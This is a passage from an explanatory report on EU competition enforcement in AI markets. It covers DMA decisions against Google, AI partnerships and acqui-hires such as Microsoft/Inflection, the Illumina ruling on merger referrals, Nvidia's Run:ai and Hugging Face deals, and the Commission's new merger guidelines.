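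The Android decision matches the brief's concern about companies favouring their own AI downstream, and the search-data decision matches its concern about preferential access to inputs. Both came long after March 2024, when Google first had to meet the underlying obligations, and Android users will have waited more than three years from that date for most of the changes. The interim measures against Meta came less than five months after the ban took effect, but they are only provisional.

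A week later the Commission also fined Google €890 million under the DMA, with €460 million for favouring its own services in Google Search and €430 million for stopping businesses from directing app users to cheaper offers elsewhere (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). Self-preferencing is on the brief's list, but these fines concerned search results and the app store, not access for rival AI models.

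### Publishers' content, cloud and chips

In December 2025 the Commission opened an antitrust investigation into Google's use of publishers' articles and YouTube videos for AI. It was examining whether publishers could refuse such use without losing their place in Google Search, and whether Google gave itself better access to content than other developers. Digital Watch's *The EU Commission opens DMA proceedings on Google interoperability and search data* also noted scrutiny of Google's treatment of publishers and rivals in its AI features. The suspected advantage over other developers fits the brief's concern about access to inputs.

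In November 2025, the Commission began examining under the DMA whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as gatekeepers, and whether the existing obligations suit cloud computing. The officials had not named a company under investigation or a suspected practice in their chip inquiry.

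## September 2024 to December 2026: partnerships, hiring deals and takeovers

An AI developer that cannot afford enough chips or cloud capacity can also get them through a partnership. A large technology company supplies computing power, and often money, in return for a minority stake or access to the developer's technology. Kowalski and colleagues cite press reports that Microsoft's partnerships with OpenAI and Mistral, and Amazon's with Anthropic, gave the start-ups computing capacity at cost in exchange for access to their technology and intellectual property.

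The larger partner may also bring customers. If Microsoft builds a start-up's model into its office software, the start-up reaches millions of people without building a sales network.

Cloud companies have an advantage over other investors in AI start-ups because part of their money comes back as spending on their services. Suppose a cloud company invests €1 billion in a start-up, which spends €700 million of it on the investor's cloud. The investor still has to pay to run the machines, but it gains a large customer as well as a stake, whereas a pension fund that invested the same sum would get only the stake.

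The officials thought such partnerships could help small developers enter the market and grow, but could also give a few companies control of important inputs and make the start-ups dependent on their partners. This dependence can build up gradually, as when a start-up adapts its software to its partner's cloud and then needs far more capacity for its next model. Few other suppliers may be able to provide that capacity, which puts the partner in a strong position when they renegotiate.

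Kowalski and colleagues named three efficiency gains that could count in a partnership's favour. The partners may combine their skills to make new products. Technical expertise may spread across the market and lead to further innovation. Costs or dependencies may also fall where an input is scarce, which may increase supply.

The officials emphasize exclusivity, writing that partnerships can be good for competition when they do not grant exclusive rights. An exclusive partnership may still produce a better product, but it does little to spread expertise. It can also worsen a shortage, as when a cloud company reserves scarce chips for one developer and leaves fewer for that developer's rivals.

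A contract can have a similar effect without an exclusivity clause. A developer that has promised most of its computing budget to one provider is free to use others but may have no money left to do so.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

A partnership counts as a concentration only if it brings lasting control, meaning the ability to exercise decisive influence. A shareholder with a majority of votes normally has control, but a minority shareholder can also have it if it can veto the budget, the business plan or the appointment of senior managers.

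The Commission examined whether Microsoft had acquired lasting control of OpenAI. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and OpenAI's staff, and Altman returned as chief executive within days. Microsoft then received an observer's seat on the board, which let it attend meetings but not vote. Kowalski and colleagues reported the preliminary conclusion that, even after these events, Microsoft had not acquired control on a lasting basis.

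The brief does not explain the conclusion that Microsoft lacked lasting control of OpenAI, but the events around Altman's dismissal partly support it. A company that controlled OpenAI could have stopped the board from dismissing him. Microsoft's job offer did put pressure on the board to reverse its decision, but influence during one crisis does not amount to lasting power over OpenAI's strategy.

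Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority closed its own inquiry into the partnership in March 2025. UK law also covers "material influence", a weaker form of control. The authority found that Microsoft had held such influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained a stronger form of control.

When OpenAI reorganised its commercial arm in October 2025, Microsoft received a stake of about 27 per cent. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity, and OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The new terms let OpenAI use other suppliers more freely, but a purchase commitment of that size can make it dependent on Microsoft. The Commission does not appear to have opened a merger review of the partnership since the brief. It could still examine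 the contracts under Articles 101 and 102, which do not require a change of control.

### Microsoft and Inflection

In March 2024 Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive and almost all of its other employees, and took a non-exclusive licence to its technology. Microsoft did not buy Inflection's shares, and Inflection continued to exist. Lawyers call this kind of deal an "acqui-hire", because the buyer hires a company's key staff instead of buying the company.

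The Commission nevertheless considered the deal a concentration. EU merger law also applies when a company gains control of part of another business, which can consist of assets. According to Kowalski and colleagues, the Commission found that Microsoft had obtained everything needed to take over Inflection's position in foundation models and chatbots. It also took into account Inflection's announced shift to its "AI studio" business. The market had therefore lost a competitor, as it would in an ordinary takeover.

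By this reasoning, a company that hires a few engineers from a rival has not merged with it, because the rival can replace them and carry on. The officials did not say what share of the staff a company would have to hire for the deal to count as a merger. The Inflection case also shows a limit of their emphasis on exclusivity. Inflection could legally keep using its technology or license it to others, but it had lost most of the people who developed it.

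The officials also saw Article 102 as a way to deal with such hiring, because a dominant AI company could be abusing its position if it hired a rival's key staff and thereby shut the rival out of the market. Article 102 has no turnover threshold, but the Commission would have to prove both dominance and the effect on competitors.

### The turnover thresholds and Illumina

Calling the Inflection deal a concentration did not give the Commission the power to review it. Companies have to notify the Commission only if their deal passes one of two turnover tests in the EU Merger Regulation. All the conditions in a column must hold:

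| Turnover | Main test | Alternative test |
|---|---|---|
| All the companies together, worldwide | over €5 billion | over €2.5 billion |
| Each of at least two companies, in the EU | over €250 million | over €100 million |
| All the companies together, in each of at least three member states | no condition | over €100 million |
| Each of at least two companies, in each of those three states | no condition | over €25 million |

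A deal that meets the turnover thresholds still falls outside the Commission's review if each company makes more than two-thirds of its EU turnover in the same member state.

Microsoft's worldwide sales far exceed €5 billion, but both tests require at least two companies to have substantial sales in the EU, and Inflection did not.

Article 22 of the regulation lets a member state ask the Commission to review a deal that falls below the thresholds if it affects trade between member states and threatens competition significantly in that state's territory. The provision was originally meant mainly for countries with no merger control of their own. In 2021 the Commission began encouraging countries to refer deals that their own merger laws did not cover. It used this approach to review the purchase of Grail, a developer of cancer tests with no sales in the EU, by Illumina, a US maker of gene-sequencing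 machines, and blocked the deal in 2022.

On 3 September 2024 the Court of Justice rejected this use of Article 22. It held that a country with its own merger rules cannot refer a deal that those rules do not allow it to review. Otherwise, companies could not tell from the thresholds whether to expect an investigation.

The judgment ended the attempt to review Microsoft's deal with Inflection. Several member states had asked the Commission to take the case, but on 18 September it announced that they had withdrawn their requests. The Commission never decided whether the deal harmed competition.

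A review might well have ended in approval. The UK authority, which also treated the deal as a merger, cleared it in September 2024 because it did not consider Inflection a strong competitor. Germany's competition authority agreed in November that hiring a team can amount to a merger, but found that Inflection had done too little business in the country for German law to apply.

The Commission can still receive referrals from countries whose own law covers a deal. Crowell & Moring's *One Year After Illumina/Grail* notes that Article 22 undoubtedly also lets countries with no merger regime refer deals. A deal involving a small AI company could still escape review, however, if the company had hardly any sales and no country with jurisdiction chose to review or refer the deal.

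### Nvidia and Run:ai

Some countries have given their authorities "call-in" powers to review deals below the ordinary national thresholds. The law firm Weil says that after the Illumina judgment, the Commission quickly shifted its focus to encouraging referrals based on these powers.

Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai became the test case. Run:ai, an Israeli start-up, makes software that manages AI computing infrastructure, for instance by dividing a data centre's chips among tasks. It had worked with Nvidia since 2020, according to a Wolters Kluwer legal commentary. Its revenues were negligible, so the deal met neither the EU thresholds nor Italy's ordinary ones.

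According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, Italy can call in a deal that appears to pose concrete risks to competition if it meets one of the country's two turnover thresholds or the parties have a combined worldwide turnover of at least €5 billion. Nvidia was large enough to satisfy the turnover condition however little Run:ai earned. Denmark and other countries have similar powers.

Italy called in Nvidia's acquisition of Run:ai for review and then asked the Commission to take over the case. The Commission accepted on 31 October 2024, and Nvidia notified the deal on 15 November. In December the Commission cleared it without conditions. It considered Nvidia likely to be dominant in data-centre graphics chips, but found that Run:ai did not have a significant market position and that customers could use other compatible software.

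The free-expression group ARTICLE 19 objected in *European Commission*, its statement on the clearance, that the deal would reinforce Nvidia's dominance in chips. It had joined other civil society organisations in requesting an in-depth investigation. They were concerned about the combination of chips and software, so Run:ai's small share of the software market does not fully answer their objection. The availability of compatible alternatives is a better answer, provided that Nvidia keeps its chips working with them.

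Nvidia had won approval but still sued the Commission in January 2025 over the referral. As Foo reported for Reuters, the outcome cannot affect the Run:ai deal, but a victory for Nvidia could further limit the Commission's power over small takeovers.

In the summary of its arguments in the Official Journal of the European Union (*Case T-15/25*, 2025), Nvidia calls Italy's powers "loosely defined, ex post, discretionary" and says that accepting a referral based on them contradicts the Illumina judgment. If an authority can decide to review a deal after it is announced, companies again cannot rely on fixed thresholds. Nvidia also argues that the Commission should interpret Article 22 narrowly because it is an exception, and that Italy made its request too late. A member state has 15 working days to ask for a referral, so whether the request was late depends on when that period began.

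The Commission's position is based on the fact that Italy had jurisdiction. In its announcement of the clearance, carried by EU Reporter, the Commission stressed that Italian law allows the competition authority to review deals below the turnover thresholds under certain conditions. The Illumina judgment concerned countries that had no such power, and in it the Court of Justice also noted that member states could lower their own thresholds. That supports the Commission's position, but with a lower threshold companies still know in advance which deals they must notify, whereas a call-in power leaves the choice to the authority.

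At a hearing in March 2026, the General Court's judges asked Nvidia why it had not challenged the call-in before the Italian courts (Boyce, 2026, *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn’t appeal Italian call-in*). The question raised another difficulty for Nvidia, because an Italian court would have been an obvious place to argue that Italy's law is too vague, if that is the real problem.

The General Court is due to rule on 16 December 2026, and the losing side can appeal on points of law. If the court rejects call-in referrals altogether, the Commission will lose its main replacement for the approach it used against Illumina. If the court finds only that Italy acted too late, the Commission could still accept these referrals, but national authorities would have to act faster.

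### Nvidia and Hugging Face

A much larger deal may soon depend on the same question. In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open AI models and data, for 12.93 billion dollars. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*, put Hugging Face's annualised revenue at 150 million dollars, so Nvidia is paying about 86 times that amount.

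Euronews' *Nvidia to buy open-source AI hub Hugging Face for $12.9bn* (2026) gives the price as €11.1 billion. At the same exchange rate, Hugging Face's revenue is about €129 million. Even if it earned all of this in the EU, it would fall short of the €250 million in the main test. To pass the alternative test, it would need more than three-quarters of its sales to be in the EU, with over €25 million in each of three member states. That is unlikely for a company with customers around the world. The revenue figure is also "annualised", which means it projects a short recent period over a full year. The regulation uses sales in the last financial year, which may have been lower.

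The Commission therefore probably cannot review the deal unless a member state refers it. Italy could try its call-in power again, since Nvidia alone meets the €5 billion condition. Germany and Austria have thresholds based on a deal's price, €400 million and €200 million respectively, which apply if the target has substantial activities in the country. If Hugging Face does enough business in either country, that country could review the deal or refer it without using a call-in power. It might still be able to do so even if Nvidia wins its case over the Run:ai deal.

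Authorities could also act under Article 102. In its 2023 *Towercast* judgment, the Court of Justice allowed them to examine a takeover by a dominant company as a possible abuse, even if the deal had escaped merger control. But they would have to prove that the takeover itself substantially hindered competition, and undoing a deal is harder than blocking it.

No EU notification or referral of Nvidia's $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face had become public by early December 2026. The US Justice Department was already asking whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and could use the platform to hurt rivals, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

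Hugging Face currently works with chips and cloud services that compete with Nvidia's. According to Stanciuc, 18 million developers and 200,000 companies use the platform, which hosts three million models. The concern is that Nvidia could gain an advantage without removing any models, by making them easier to run on its own chips or giving rival chips slower technical support. Many developers might then choose whichever chips are easiest to use.

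Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that Hugging Face will stay open and that developers will choose their own models, clouds and "computing platforms". MLex's *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line* predicts that this promise will become the central issue in the antitrust reviews. Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep it, because Hugging Face would be worth much less if developers stopped trusting it. But a public statement does not bind Nvidia as a formal commitment to an authority would, and subtle favouritism might not drive many users away.

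The deal has supporters in Europe too. Ossowski (2026), in *Could NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face boost the EU's AI sovereignty?*, notes that Hugging Face's founders are French and that half its employees work in Paris. Open models let European companies and governments run AI on their own machines and rely less on large foreign providers. This is a good argument for open models, but Hugging Face already offers them without belonging to Nvidia. To justify the takeover, Nvidia would need to show that its money or technology would improve the platform in ways Hugging Face could not achieve alone.

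Nvidia made a deal like Microsoft's with Inflection when it licensed the technology of Groq, a chip company, and hired its top executives in a deal worth 20 billion dollars. Stan writes that the US Justice Department was reportedly examining whether Nvidia had chosen this form to avoid a merger review. Under the Commission's reasoning on Inflection, the deal would count as a merger, whatever its form, if the licence and the people who moved were enough to transfer Groq's market position to Nvidia.

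### The new merger guidelines

On 7 December 2026 the Commission adopted new guidelines for assessing mergers. The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026) reports that they replace guidelines from 2004 and 2008 and apply to deals notified from 1 January 2027. If the Hugging Face deal is notified on or after that date, it will be among the first the Commission assesses under the new guidelines.

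For the first time, the guidelines explain how the Commission will assess killer acquisitions, one of the risks listed in the brief. They also introduce an "Innovation Shield" for mergers that the Commission considers unproblematic. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the shield in the April draft covered certain deals involving small innovative companies or research projects. The Commission would in principle not find that such deals significantly harmed competition.

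Both ideas concern promising start-ups that large companies want to buy. Founders and investors often hope to sell their start-up one day, so making a sale easier can encourage them to take the risk of starting one. But the start-up may also be the buyer's most dangerous future rival. How well the shield works will depend on whether its conditions can distinguish start-ups that would have become serious rivals from those that would not, before anyone knows how they would have developed.

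Presenting the draft, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen spoke of helping companies "thrive, scale and innovate" (Cleary Gottlieb, 2026), while Ribera warned against "an accumulation of power that can be abused". The draft gave more attention to efficiency gains, but a law-firm analysis on Mondaq expected the burden of proving them to remain high.

Market shares still matter under the April draft. It called a share of 10 to just under 25 per cent "moderate" and one of 50 per cent or more "very high", according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The problem the brief raised of how to measure an AI company's share therefore remains. Alder, the invented chatbot from earlier, could fall into either category, depending on the measure.

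Another article on Mondaq lists labour markets, non-controlling minority stakes and AI among the new areas that the draft covered. These additions could help the Commission examine how a merger affects competition for engineers, or what happens when a merging company also owns part of a rival. But guidelines cannot change the turnover thresholds or the definition of a concentration, which only the EU's legislators can amend. Minority stakes that do not give control therefore remain outside the Merger Regulation.
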